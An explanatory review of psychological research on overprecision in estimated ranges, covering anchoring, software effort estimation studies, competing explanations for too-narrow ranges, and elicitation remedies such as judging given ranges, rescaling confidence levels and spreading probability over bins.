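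Soll and Klayman suggest that each question prompts a new search of memory. If a manager asks a developer for a range that she is 80% sure will contain a task's duration, the developer may think of one similar task, which took 6 days, and allow a little on each side. If the manager instead asks how many days she is 90% sure the task won't exceed, she has a reason to think of a supplier who was late or a test that kept failing. The question about the low end may remind her of a job she finished quickly by reusing old code. The two ends then rest on different memories, and a question about the median may add a third set.

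A 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen also supports this. They asked one group for both ends of a range and two other groups for one end each. Joining the separate ends produced a wider range than individuals gave when asked for both. Tversky and Kahneman's participants also gave only one end for each quantity, and the 52% hit rate calculated from their answers is closer to Soll and Klayman's 57% than to the 39% for single ranges. The two studies used different questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

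Nobody in these experiments recorded what people were thinking, so separate searches remain a hypothesis. A person who starts from a different point for each end would produce the same pattern. The practical advice is the same either way, and it adds one question. The manager would ask the developer for the number of days she is 90% sure the task will exceed, then separately for the number she is 90% sure it will not exceed.

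### Asking for the range before the best guess

Several procedures for questioning experts ask for the ends of the range first, partly to keep people from anchoring on a best guess. One is the four-step method, which asks for the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess and then the person's confidence that the truth lies within the range. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested the order in three online experiments. One group gave a best guess, then the low value, the high value and their confidence, while the other gave the best guess last.

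All the answers were percentages. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. To prevent people from looking up the answers, the researchers also asked about other participants, such as what share had petted a cat in the past three days.

Mandel and colleagues rescaled every range to 80% confidence because people chose their own confidence levels. For example, they multiplied each side of a range given with 60% confidence by 80/60.

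| Experiment | People | Order | Average width (points) | Hit rate at 80% | Average error of best guess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | Guess first | 42.0 | 62.4% | 22.1 |
| | | Guess last | 42.7 | 67.6% | 20.5 |
| 1b | 217 | Guess first | 43.6 | 67.5% | 21.6 |
| | | Guess last | 41.4 | 67.1% | 19.7 |
| 2 | 154 | Guess first | 38.6 | 60.5% | 21.5 |
| | | Guess last | 41.9 | 64.3% | 20.1 |

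The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or their hit rate. Across the three experiments, the hit rate averaged about 2.6 points higher when the guess came last. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of individual scores, the true difference is between about 1 point lower and 6 points higher. There could therefore be a small anchoring effect, but one that size would explain little of the gap between these hit rates and 80%. Part of the gap comes from the rescaling, which stretches ranges slightly less than a bell curve would require.

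Giving the range first slightly improved the best guess, reducing the average error of about 21 percentage points by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Mandel and colleagues think this gain is too small to justify three extra questions if the questioner wants only the best guess. Someone who needs the ends anyway can get the small gain without extra questions by asking for the ends first.

These experiments also failed to reproduce Block and Harper's finding that a written guess improves the range. The samples were much larger, which favours the newer result. But Mandel and colleagues always put the best guess on a different page from the range, so people may not have seen it while choosing the ends. Block and Harper found a benefit only when the guess was on the sheet in front of participants. Percentages are also a gentler test, because an answer between 0 and 100 can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand.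 Mandel and colleagues also kept only 550 of the 1,312 people they recruited. They dropped the rest for reasons such as failing attention checks or giving a best guess outside their own range, so the results describe fairly careful participants.

### When the number comes from someone else

A client or manager often mentions a figure before asking for an estimate. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes experiments by Erik Løhre, a psychologist at Simula Research Laboratory, with 381 professional software developers. In one, he asked some of them whether a searchable library website would take less than ten hours to build. They estimated 30 hours, while developers given no figure estimated about 60.

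High figures had the same effect. Løhre asked another group how likely it was that a web application for displaying maps would take less than 1,000 hours. Nearly all of them correctly saw that 1,000 hours was too high, but their own estimates still averaged 160 hours, four times the 40 hours that developers gave when asked an open question.

Løhre and Jørgensen (2016), in *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*, found that an anchor influenced estimates as strongly when it was less precise or came from a less credible source, such as someone who knows nothing about programming.

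Telling people to ignore the figure doesn't remove the effect either. In another experiment, researchers told software professionals that a client expected a job to take 800, 40 or 4 hours, and asked them to disregard this. Their median estimates were 300, 100 and 60 hours, respectively, compared with 160 for a group that had heard no figure. The implausible 4-hour figure lowered estimates more than the 40-hour one did. When researchers paid software companies for estimates in a field experiment, the effect was somewhat weaker than in the laboratory. Training may also help, since a workshop on judgment biases substantially reduced the influence of a misleading productivity figure in experiments with 410 developers.

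Psychologists disagree about the cause. People may start at the supplied figure and adjust too little, or they may assume that a client who mentions ten hours has a reason for it. A low figure may also bring quick and simple solutions to mind. This would be the reverse of Soll and Klayman's explanation, in which separate questions about the two ends prompt people to think of both easy and difficult cases.

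All these experiments measured a single estimate, not the ends of a range. If the ends stay in proportion to the middle value, the whole range moves with it. Suppose a developer would have estimated 60 hours with a range of 40 to 90, and a client's remark brings the estimate down to 30. The range becomes 20 to 45, and a job that takes 60 hours falls outside it. The error is then in the centre of the range, as in the Norwegian software project, and widening the range would not correct it.

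#### Market prices as anchors

An outside number can also contain real information. Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014), in *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring "Bias"*, tested this in DAGGRE, a prediction market on world events sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Participants changed the market's current probability when they disagreed with it. The researchers suspected that people who saw that probability would stay too close to it, so they required half of the forecasters to give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability before they could see the market.

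Forecasters who had committed to a forecast before seeing the market moved towards it once they saw it. Their first changes to the market probability did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen it from the beginning. Their Brier score, which measures the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes (lower is better), was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for the others, a difference that could be chance. Olson and colleagues conclude that the pull of earlier forecasts is not a bias, since it doesn't make forecasts less accurate.

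The evidence for that conclusion is modest. Only 80 people in the three-point group and 145 in the other changed a market probability, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from committing first. It also doesn't show whether a person's own middle value narrows the range, because Olson and colleagues did not report the width or hit rate of the three-point estimates. The study does help distinguish two kinds of outside number. A market price reflects what other forecasters know, so moving towards it can be sensible, but a client's hope that a job will take ten hours usually gives the developer no information about the work.

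### Whose number it is

The source of the middle value matters more than when the questioner asks for it. The estimator's own fresh guess does little or no harm to the ends of the range, and may improve them if it stays in view, so the questioner can ask for it at any point. Asking for the ends separately has the largest measured benefit of any change described here. A figure from a client, a budget or an earlier official plan should stay out of sight until the estimator has written down all three numbers. If the outside figure has evidence behind it, as a market price does, the estimator can revise afterwards, leaving a record of how far the number moved.

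The division is less clean in practice. A developer who heard the client's figure last week may give a "best guess" that is largely the client's, and writing it down will not remove the influence. The experiments on people's own guesses used numbers that were minutes old and that nobody had reason to defend. They did not test experts who had to put a P10 and a P90 around a central estimate they had already published and argued for in public.

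## Other reasons why ranges come out too narrow

People who write down their own best guess give ranges about as good as those of people who don't, so anchoring on that guess explains little of why ranges are too narrow. Psychologists have offered four other explanations. People may make random errors in setting the width, rely on the few cases they can remember, prefer a narrower, more useful range to a safer one, or sense that they are uncertain without knowing how much to widen the range. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

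### Random error in the width

Suppose a historian gives 1800 to 1840 as her 80% range for the date of an invention, and this is the right width for what she knows. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, a range ten years shorter, from 1805 to 1835, would contain the date 66% of the time, and a range ten years longer, from 1795 to 1845, would contain it 89% of the time. The shorter range lowers her hit rate by 14 points, while the longer one raises it by only 9, because the years near the centre are more likely than the years further out. If half her ranges are too short by this amount and half are too long, her hit rate is about 78%, even though their average width is right.

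Random error can produce some overprecision even in people with no tendency towards narrow ranges. It should also make the widths of ranges vary at random, so a wide range is a poor sign that a question is hard. The records of software activities, Norwegian state projects and oil fields all fit this.

The effect is too small to explain most of the shortfall, though. A range can't be less than zero years wide, so errors that balance out are largest when someone gives a single year half the time and an 80-year range the other half. Even then, the ranges would contain the truth about 50% of the time, compared with 39% for the single 80% ranges that Soll and Klayman collected.

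Researchers have separated random error from bias by comparing the error that people's ranges implied with the error they actually made. If 1800 to 1840 is an 80% range on a bell curve, the true date should lie about 12.5 years from the middle on average. A 30-year range implies an average error of 9.3 years and a 50-year range implies 15.6. These also average about 12.5, because the implied error is proportional to the width. Random mistakes in width therefore cancel out in this measure, although they don't in the hit rate. The actual error is the average distance between people's central estimates and the truth. If it matches the implied error, the ranges are wide enough on average, and noise explains any shortfall in the hit rate. If it is larger, the ranges are too narrow.

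By this test, noise explained only part of the shortfall in Soll and Klayman's experiments. In the worst cases, people's ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how accurate their information was.

The comparison treats random error in the centre of a range differently. If the historian's range shifts ten years in either direction, its chance of containing the date falls from 80% to 71%, so shifts in opposite directions never offset each other. These shifts also add to her actual error, so she should widen her ranges to allow for them. If she doesn't, the method counts this as overprecision.

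### Too few remembered cases

A person asked to give a range for the population of Burma may think of a few other Asian countries and use the spread of their populations. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) argue in *The naïve intuitive statistician* that people describe the cases they have in mind accurately, but take the spread of those few cases as the spread of the whole class. The range can therefore come out too narrow without any bias in memory or reasoning.

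A small sample usually spans less than the full class, because extreme cases are rare, and its centre usually differs from that of the class. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, calculated the effect of both errors for someone who remembers four cases from a bell curve and takes the middle half of them as a 50% range. That range would contain only 39% of the class if the sample were perfectly centred, and 34% once the error in the centre is included.

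A range from the lowest to the highest remembered case will often miss the new case if people remember only a few, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the remembered cases and the new one are random draws from the same class, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the order. With three remembered cases, it has a 50% chance of being the lowest or highest of the four, which puts it outside the range. With *n* remembered cases, the chance is 2/(*n* + 1). A developer would need to remember nine comparable tasks for the span from shortest to longest to be an 80% range, and 99 for a 98% range.

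Hansson and colleagues simulated the process using the populations of 188 countries. For each country, the program drew a few others from the same continent and built ranges from them. With samples of three countries, ranges meant to always include the true population did so only about half the time.

#### Producing ranges and judging them

The account also predicts that people will be fairly accurate when they judge the probability that a value falls inside a range someone else has chosen, even though the ranges they set from the same memories are badly overconfident. This is because the share of remembered cases that fall inside a given range is, on average, close to the right probability even when the sample is small.

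To test this, Hansson and colleagues had twenty students each produce 120 ranges for the populations of countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Twenty others judged the probability that each of these ranges contained the true population. The students who produced the ranges were significantly more overconfident than those who judged them. When the judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

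The judges were still overconfident by about ten points, although the simulation had predicted almost no overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues suggest that both groups may have remembered the same countries. If everyone thinks of China, India and Japan, the judge has no independent sample to reveal that the range is too narrow.

#### A limit of about five

Hansson, Juslin and Winman suggest in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (2004) that short-term memory limits how many cases people can use at once. In their experiment, 26 people learned the invented incomes of 136 companies with feedback, half going through the list twice and half four times. The longer training produced more accurate point estimates but no better calibration, and a simulated sample of five companies fitted both groups best. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) reached the same conclusion from four further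 experiments, in which participants sometimes guessed values they demonstrably knew to be the least likely.

In 2003 Hansson and colleagues expected experts to be better calibrated because they know more cases. But if experts can also hold only about five cases in mind, their advantage is that those five resemble the new case more closely. Their ranges would then be narrower and better centred without containing the truth more often. McKenzie and colleagues found roughly this pattern among information technology professionals.

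#### Evidence that people see enough spread

Two studies found that people report distributions that are too wide. If people mistook the spread of a few cases for the spread of the class, their distributions should be too narrow. In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) tested people with chance devices, such as a board on which a ball bounces through rows of pegs into one of several bins. People's probabilities for the bins were flatter than the true ones. Nisbett and Kunda (1985) found that students also overstated the spread of their peers' attitudes and habits, by about 10%.

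The small-sample account can partly explain these results, because people in such tests assign probabilities to set values, and the account predicts that they will do this fairly well. It explains the widths of ranges less well. The model did not predict the difference in width between the two training groups in the company experiment. It also predicts that a 50% range will be much narrower than a 99% range, since the middle half of five cases spans less than all five. Hansson and colleagues' students widened their ranges as the confidence level rose, but each student saw several levels. The programming students in Jørgensen's experiment, who saw only one level each, gave equally wide ranges at 50% and 99%.

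### A useful answer instead of a safe one

Those students may have ignored the percentage because they were answering a more familiar question. Yaniv and Foster argued in 1995 that people trade accuracy against informativeness when they give a range. Someone who hears that a journey will take between three hours and five days learns almost nothing, although the range is very likely to be right. In their account, both speakers and listeners prefer a narrow range that misses slightly to a wide one that contains the true value.

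The interval score can measure this preference. It rewards an honest 80% range only if it penalizes each day by which the outcome misses the range ten times as heavily as each day of width. If a listener minds a day of miss only four times as much as a day of width, the best range for her runs from P25 to P75, whatever percentage she asks for. The usual hit rates for 90% ranges, 30% to 60%, are what people with calibrated beliefs would get if they treated a miss as three to five times as bad as the same amount of extra width.

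If people narrow their ranges to be more informative, we would expect them not to fully believe those ranges. Researchers tested this by collecting ten 90% ranges from each person and then asking them how many of the ten they thought contained the truth. The average answer was about six. The wish to be informative could also explain why asking about each end separately produces wider ranges. A narrow range is more informative than a wide one, but a P90 of 20 days is just as informative as a P90 of 14.

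#### How software managers rated two developers

Developers also have a reason to give narrow ranges because wide ones make them look incompetent. One told Jørgensen and colleagues that a very wide range "will be interpreted as a total lack of competence", and that he would rather miss more often than give a meaningless answer. To test whether he was right about how wide ranges are interpreted, the researchers ran a fourth study, Study D, with 37 software professionals, all with some project management experience.

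The participants first had a short training in ranges and confidence levels. They then compared two imaginary developers who had estimated the same five tasks, and saw the actual effort for each task. In the first scenario, both developers claimed 90% confidence and gave the same most likely values. One gave narrow ranges, three of which contained the actual effort, and the other gave wide ranges, four of which did. In the second scenario, both developers gave the same ranges, three of which contained the actual effort, but one claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%.

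| Question | The more overconfident developer | The better-calibrated developer | No difference or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different widths, same confidence** | | | |
| Whose estimates would you prefer? | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Who knew more about the tasks? | 29 | 1 | 7 |
| Who knew more about the uncertainty? | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| **Same widths, different confidence** | | | |
| Whose estimates would you prefer? | 15 | 14 | 8 |
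| Who knew more about the tasks? | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Who knew more about the uncertainty? | 3 | 23 | 11 |

Nearly everyone preferred the developer who gave narrow ranges, including people who thought the other developer understood the uncertainty better. In the second scenario, the two developers differed only in how well they knew the uncertainty. One had exactly the right confidence and the other was far too sure, yet the participants split evenly between them. Of the 15 who preferred the overconfident developer, 11 said the other knew more about the uncertainty.

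The managers' choice in the first scenario was more reasonable than it looks. The narrow ranges had a total width of 18.5 and missed by a total of 5, while the wide ranges had a total width of 59 and missed by 1. On the interval score for 90% ranges, where lower is better, the wide ranges score 79 and the narrow ones 118.5. On the score for 80% ranges, they are practically tied, at 69 for the wide ranges and 68.5 for the narrow ones. A manager who cares a little less about misses than a 90% range implies would be right to choose the narrow ranges. This defence doesn't apply to the second scenario, because there a lower stated confidence doesn't make the ranges any wider.

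Study D measured preferences on paper, using five tasks, and its participants interpreted "minimum" and "maximum" in widely different ways. The preference may be stronger in real projects because managers seldom see the actual effort next to the range.

#### Whether such ranges show overconfidence

If people give narrow ranges to be useful, a low hit rate is weak evidence of how sure they are. A developer may privately think that a task could take anywhere from 3 to 25 days and still answer "5 to 10", as she would in conversation. On this view, her answer is a sensible guess and not a report of her 90% range. Most everyday answers would be useless if they were wide enough to rarely miss. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) argues more broadly that calibration scores are an excellent guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were, but a flawed guide to how rational those judgments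 were.

One reply is that people rarely need 90% ranges in ordinary conversation, so conversational habits don't excuse a narrow range when someone explicitly asks for 90%. People who give their usual kind of answer have misunderstood the question, and a planner who treats that answer as a P5 and a P95 will go wrong even if the mistake was reasonable. The expected score of six out of ten also leaves some of the shortfall unexplained, since 90% ranges often contain the truth less than 60% of the time.

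Defenders of narrow ranges point out that most experiments give people no reason to report their true 90% ranges. Paying for hits would only reward absurdly wide ranges, but paying by the interval score could test this argument. If people know their true ranges but don't report them, the payment should make the reported ranges much wider.

Experiments on behaviour can avoid the problem because nobody has to state a range. Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, asked people to estimate the local high temperature on randomly chosen days and rewarded accuracy with lottery tickets. In some trials, close guesses in either direction could earn tickets. In others, errors in one direction earned nothing. Someone who is unsure by ten degrees should then shift their guess further in the safe direction than someone who is unsure by two, so the size of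 the shift shows how sure people are.

The participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by less than their actual knowledge justified. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that participants who were more confident in their estimates adjusted them less. A wish to be informative can't explain this, because nobody learned anything from a small margin, and participants lost tickets by leaving one. The preference for useful answers probably leads people to state narrower ranges than they believe, but the ranges they believe are also too narrow.

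### Doubt that people average instead of adding

A range for one event has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world, such as the differences between commuting times in Philadelphia. Epistemic uncertainty is the judge's ignorance, for example about the average commuting time there. A calibrated judge's distribution for a randomly chosen commuter's time must be wider than the true distribution of commuting times, because the judge may be wrong about the average.

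If the two kinds of uncertainty are independent, their variances add. Suppose similar tasks vary with a standard deviation of 3 days, and a developer's uncertainty about their average has a standard deviation of 4 days. Her distribution for the next task should have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 days. If she averaged the two figures instead, she would get 3.5 days. If her uncertainty about the average had a standard deviation of only 1 day, the correct figure would be about 3.2 days, but averaging would give 2, which is less than the variation between tasks alone.

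Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found signs that people do something like this. The questions covered everyday subjects such as commutes, incomes, house prices and temperatures in American cities, and the cities were picked at random so that trick questions could not produce the result. Participants moved sliders to show how likely a random person, home or day was to fall in each of several bins. They earned more if they reported their true beliefs, and they weren't asked for a range that they might have narrowed for a listener's benefit.

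#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, with 594 people, the researchers scored how concentrated each distribution was, from 0 for equal probability in every bin to 1 for all the probability in one bin. The true distributions averaged 0.40 and the participants' averaged 0.44, so people had a roughly accurate idea of how much the world varies. But they often favoured the wrong bins, so their knowledge justified a concentration of only 0.24. On average, they gave their favoured bins about ten percentage points too much probability.

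Some participants learned the median for each city, such as the median income in Cleveland. Their distributions were better centred than those of participants without the median, but almost as concentrated (0.43, against 0.44). They were better calibrated only because they were more often right. Participants without the median should have spread their probabilities more widely but didn't.

The second experiment made the missing information hard to overlook. Some of the 672 participants learned the most common bin for the first three questions and then read that they would no longer get this help. After that, they spread their probabilities no more widely than the other groups did.

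The third experiment, with 960 people who had passed a mathematics quiz, was designed to find the reason. One group chose the bin they thought most common and estimated the chance that a random person would fall in it. The other group estimated the share of people in the most common bin, whichever it was. The first figure should be lower, because the chosen bin might not be the most common one. But the averages were almost equal, at 41% for the chance and 42% for the share. The true share in the most common bin was also 41%, while the bins that people chose held only 28%.

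Half of the participants also rated how confident they were of identifying the most common bin. Those who were "not at all confident" estimated a chance 14 points below the other group's share. Doubt about the bin should lower the estimate, and these were the only participants whose estimates were well calibrated. Those who were "extremely confident" estimated a chance 15 points above the share, although even a person who is certain of the right bin should only match it. Their confidence about the bin had raised their estimate, much as averaging would.

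#### How far the result goes

The researchers assigned information at random in the first two experiments, but in the third they only recorded how confident people felt. People who choose high numbers on one scale may also choose them on another. This can't fully explain the third experiment's results, because confidence made much less difference to estimates of the share, but it weakens the case that averaging is the exact mechanism. In the first two experiments, people with less information showed no sign of spreading their probabilities more, whereas in the third, people who felt unsure did. Perhaps the missing information didn't make people feel less sure. Asking about confidence also had no effect on the average estimate, so reminding people of their ignorance may not be enough to correct a range.

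Soll and colleagues acknowledge that the participants came from online panels, received small bonuses and had to express their beliefs in an unfamiliar way. Experts who assess risk for a living might combine the two kinds of doubt correctly.

### Overlooking the ways to be wrong

Moore (2022) argues in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* that overprecision has a more general cause. People fail to consider all the ways they could be wrong, which is hard to do when there are many. When an engineer forgets a task, a shared supplier and a possible strike, each omission narrows the range. If the sources of error are independent and equally large, a range 40% as wide as it should be corresponds to considering only about one source in six, since 0.4² is 0.16.

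Moore's theory predicts more overprecision when a question leaves more room for error. That fits the contrast between estimates of quantities, which can be wrong in many ways, and choices between two answers, which can be wrong in only one way and where Klayman and colleagues found little overconfidence. It also fits the advantage of asking about each end of a range separately, if each question brings new possibilities to mind.

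Nobody can list all the ways to be wrong in advance, so the theory can explain almost any narrow range after the fact. It would be easier to test if it predicted how many possibilities a given question brings to mind. Moore calls overprecision a property of thinking systems in general, not only of people, but weather forecasters avoid it. Tomassini's trained auditors nearly did, as did the newer language models in Vivalt's test. The instructions in that test named both kinds of doubt that Soll and colleagues' participants failed to add.

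## Having people judge a given range or fill in bins

People who set the two ends of a range usually place them too close together, but they make smaller mistakes when they judge how likely a given range is to contain the answer. Several remedies therefore have the questioner supply the values and the respondent supply the probabilities. In two software companies, developers who answered this way gave probabilities close to the observed frequencies. The best-known version, in which people spread 100% over a set of bins, also produces ranges that contain the truth more often, but some of the improvement depends on how the questioner draws the bins.

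### What people think of a "90%" range

Asking people to think again does little to improve their ranges. In a recent experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people estimated each quantity twice and gave a 90% range both times. Their ranges contained the truth 30% to 34% of the time on the first attempt and 31% to 35% on the second. The results differed very little between the strategies people used, which included considering the opposite of their first answer.

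In five experiments in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that people asked to judge a "90%" range sometimes put the chance that it contained the answer at 50% or less. The actual hit rates were even lower. As with Jørgensen's programming students, the width of the ranges hardly changed with the confidence requested, whether the instructions used numbers or words.

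Teigen and Jørgensen conclude that the width of a range and people's confidence in it have different causes, so neither can be used in place of the other. If so, the probability someone gives to an existing range is more informative than the probability requested when they produced it. Suppose a manager asks a developer for a 90% range and she writes "5 to 10 days". If he then asks how likely the task is to take between 5 and 10 days and she answers 60%, he should treat 5 to 10 days as a 60% range.

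In two experiments reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004), people who produced ranges were overconfident, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that the same ranges contained the quantity. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models people as answering by drawing samples from memory, treats this contrast as one of the established facts a theory has to explain. The improvement isn't always so complete, since the judges in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues remained somewhat overconfident.

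Winman and colleagues also designed a way to reach a range at a chosen confidence level by asking people only to judge ranges they are given. Suppose the manager wants an 80% range from a developer whose best guess is 6 days. He offers 5 to 8 days, and she gives it a 45% chance. He widens it to 4 to 11, and she says 70%. He widens it again to 3 to 14, and he stops when she says 80%. If she had given a probability above 80%, he would have offered a narrower range. The first range can be built around the respondent's own guess, another person's guess or a random value. These ranges showed less overprecision than ranges that people set directly, but when the same people went back to setting their own ranges, those were as narrow as before.

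### Asking for the chance of exceeding a maximum

A manager preparing a bid or a budget often needs to know how likely the project is to exceed a particular figure. In *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, Jørgensen proposes asking the developer for that probability directly. The developer first gives a most likely value, say 1,000 hours. Someone else then picks a maximum, such as twice that value, and asks how likely the work is to take longer than 2,000 hours. Because the developer has already written down an estimate, the manager's figure cannot influence it the way a client's remark can.

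Jørgensen and Teigen first tried this with 29 developers and project managers from a Norwegian company. One group gave a 90% range for each task. The other gave the probability that the actual effort would fall between half and twice their own estimate, limits based on a NASA handbook for software managers. Everyone practised on ten projects, then estimated thirty tasks and learned the actual effort after each.

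| | Practice projects | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 11–20 | Tasks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own 90% range:** stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 58% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| **Half to twice the estimate:** average stated confidence | 83% | 73% | 71% | 71% |
| Hit rate | 83% | 67% | 69% | 73% |

The people who set their own ranges improved slowly with feedback. Those who judged a given range were close to calibrated from the beginning.

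Jørgensen then repeated the comparison on real work. Over about eighteen months, two software companies used one of the two questions, chosen at random, on each of 70 projects. In 47 projects, the estimators gave a 90% range, and 74% of these ranges contained the actual effort. Calibrated ranges would have a hit rate this low only about 0.2% of the time. In the other 23, the estimators gave the probability that the work would take more than half the most likely effort and, separately, the probability that it would take less than twice that effort. These probabilities averaged 88%, and the predicted outcomes occurred 87% of the time. With so few projects, the true frequency could easily be ten points higher or lower. These projects also had larger estimation errors (36% on average, against 22%), so the good result was not due to easier work.

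#### Why the question may help

One reason Jørgensen gives is that the question fits what people remember. A project manager who knows that about one in ten past projects overran its estimate by more than 50% can answer directly that a new project has a 10% chance of doing the same. To give a P90, the manager would have to find the percentage overrun that only a tenth of past projects exceeded and apply it to the new estimate.

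The developer also no longer chooses the width of the range. Managers tend to prefer developers who give narrow ranges, but a developer doesn't risk looking incompetent by doubting a maximum that someone else proposed.

Jørgensen tested only wide ranges and high confidence, and warns that the advantage of judging a given range may shrink or vanish for narrower ranges at 60% or 70% confidence. This way of asking also did not help estimators tell risky projects from safe ones. In the field study, the correlation between the estimators' uncertainty and their actual error was 0.26 for both ways of asking.

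#### Turning the answer back into a 90% range

To get a P5 and a P95 from the probability of a fixed range, a planner has to assume a distribution. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, used a lognormal. If a developer estimates 6 days and gives a 75% chance that the work will take between half and twice that (3 to 12 days), a lognormal with its median at 6 puts the P5 at about 2.2 days (6 divided by 2.7) and the P95 at about 16 days (6 multiplied by 2.7).

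The 2019 paper applies this to 28 participants in the first experiment, fourteen from each group, and their thirty tasks. It reanalyzes the same data, so it is not new evidence, but it measures more than the hit rate.

| Average for the group | Own 90% range | Judged range, converted to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 66% | 88% |
| Width divided by midpoint | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Correlation between width and error | −0.08 | −0.05 |
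| Average error of the single estimate | 4.96 | 4.85 |
| Score for the whole distribution (lower is better) | 4.28 | 3.92 |

The judged ranges were about a quarter wider than the ranges people set themselves, and much better calibrated. Eight of the fourteen people who judged ranges had hit rates within five percentage points of 90%, compared with one of the fourteen who set their own. The worst calibrated person in the experiment gave ranges so narrow that only 10% of them contained the actual effort.

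The last row shows a smaller gain in the continuous ranked probability score, which is like an interval score for a whole distribution. For a forecaster who gives one number with no uncertainty, it equals the average error. The distributions from people who set their own ranges therefore scored about 14% better than their bare estimates, and the distributions from judged ranges scored about 19% better. The two methods differ greatly in how often the range contains the actual value, but only modestly in the overall quality of the distribution. Neither group's range widths indicated which tasks were riskier.

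### Low, high, best guess, then confidence

In the four-step method, people choose a range they are comfortable with and then, as the last step, say how confident they are in it. The questioner does not set a probability in advance.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested this method in three studies in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. Groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). If errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have needed to be about 29% wider to reach 80%.

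Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies asked different people about different subjects. Two of their own three studies compared the method directly with a three-point procedure that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step method did better by 0.61 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so its true advantage could be very large or almost nothing. Mandel and colleagues' online participants, who also gave their own confidence levels, had hit rates of 60% to 68% after rescaling, much like those of the experts.

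#### Rescaling to a common level

Since people choose their own confidence level, one expert may give a 60% range and another a 90% range. The analyst has to convert them to the same level before comparing or combining them, and the result depends on the conversion rule. For example, if a developer gives a range of 5 to 10 days with a best guess of 6 and 60% confidence, a planner who wants an 80% range has to widen it.

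- **In proportion to the percentages.** Mandel and colleagues' rule multiplies each side by 80/60, or 1.33. The low side goes from 1 day to 1.33 and the high side from 4 days to 5.33, which gives 4.7 to 11.3 days.
- **On a bell curve.** An 80% range is 1.52 times as wide as a 60% range, which gives 4.5 to 12.1 days.
- **On a bell curve for the logarithms.** The ratios 6/5 and 10/6 are raised to the power 1.52, which gives 4.5 to 13.1 days.

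The proportional rule also shrinks ranges too little when the stated confidence is above the target, and it can produce impossible values. With a best guess of 6 days, a low of 1 day and 50% confidence, the rescaled low end would be minus 2 days. Rescaling the logarithms instead avoids negative values and suits quantities that people judge in multiples.

All three rules assume the 60% is accurate. If the developer's 60% ranges contain the outcome only 45% of the time, rescaling them produces 80% ranges that are also too narrow.

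#### Starting from a quick range

The same arithmetic works with an observed hit rate in place of a stated confidence. This helps people who have heard that ranges are too narrow, since they may already have widened theirs and can't tell how much further to go. They can instead write down reasonable bounds quickly, without aiming at any probability, and then widen them by a fixed amount.

The Harvard students' 50% ranges contained about a third of the true values. On a bell curve, a range that contains a third of the values must be made about 1.56 times as wide to contain half. If the developer's quick bounds are 5 and 10 days, their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 7.1 days, and the widened 50% range is about 4.1 to 12.1 days. A range three times as wide as the widened one, on the same scale, would serve as a 95% range.

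The factor is right only for a typical person on a typical question. Alpert and Raiffa thought telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because the error varied so much between questions and people.

### Spreading 100% over bins

Instead of judging one given range, people can judge a set of ranges that covers every possible value. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divide the scale into bins and ask people to give each bin a probability, with the probabilities totaling 100%. They call this method SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). They expected it to reduce overprecision because people have to consider extreme values that would not otherwise come to mind.

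#### From bins to a 90% range

Suppose the developer fills in bins for her task like this:

| Days | Probability | Part used in the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 0% | none |
| 2 to 4 | 9% | all |
| 4 to 6 | 24% | all |
| 6 to 8 | 30% | all |
| 8 to 10 | 16% | all |
| 10 to 12 | 10% | all |
| 12 to 14 | 7% | one-seventh |
| 14 or more | 4% | none |

Haran and colleagues' procedure starts with the most probable bin, 6 to 8 days, and adds neighbouring bins as long as the total stays at or below 90%. Taking the more probable neighbour each time gives totals of 30%, 54%, 70%, 80% and 89%. The remaining percentage point comes from the next bin, 12 to 14 days, which holds 7%, so the range extends a seventh of the way into it, or 0.3 days. The 90% range is therefore 2 to 12.3 days.

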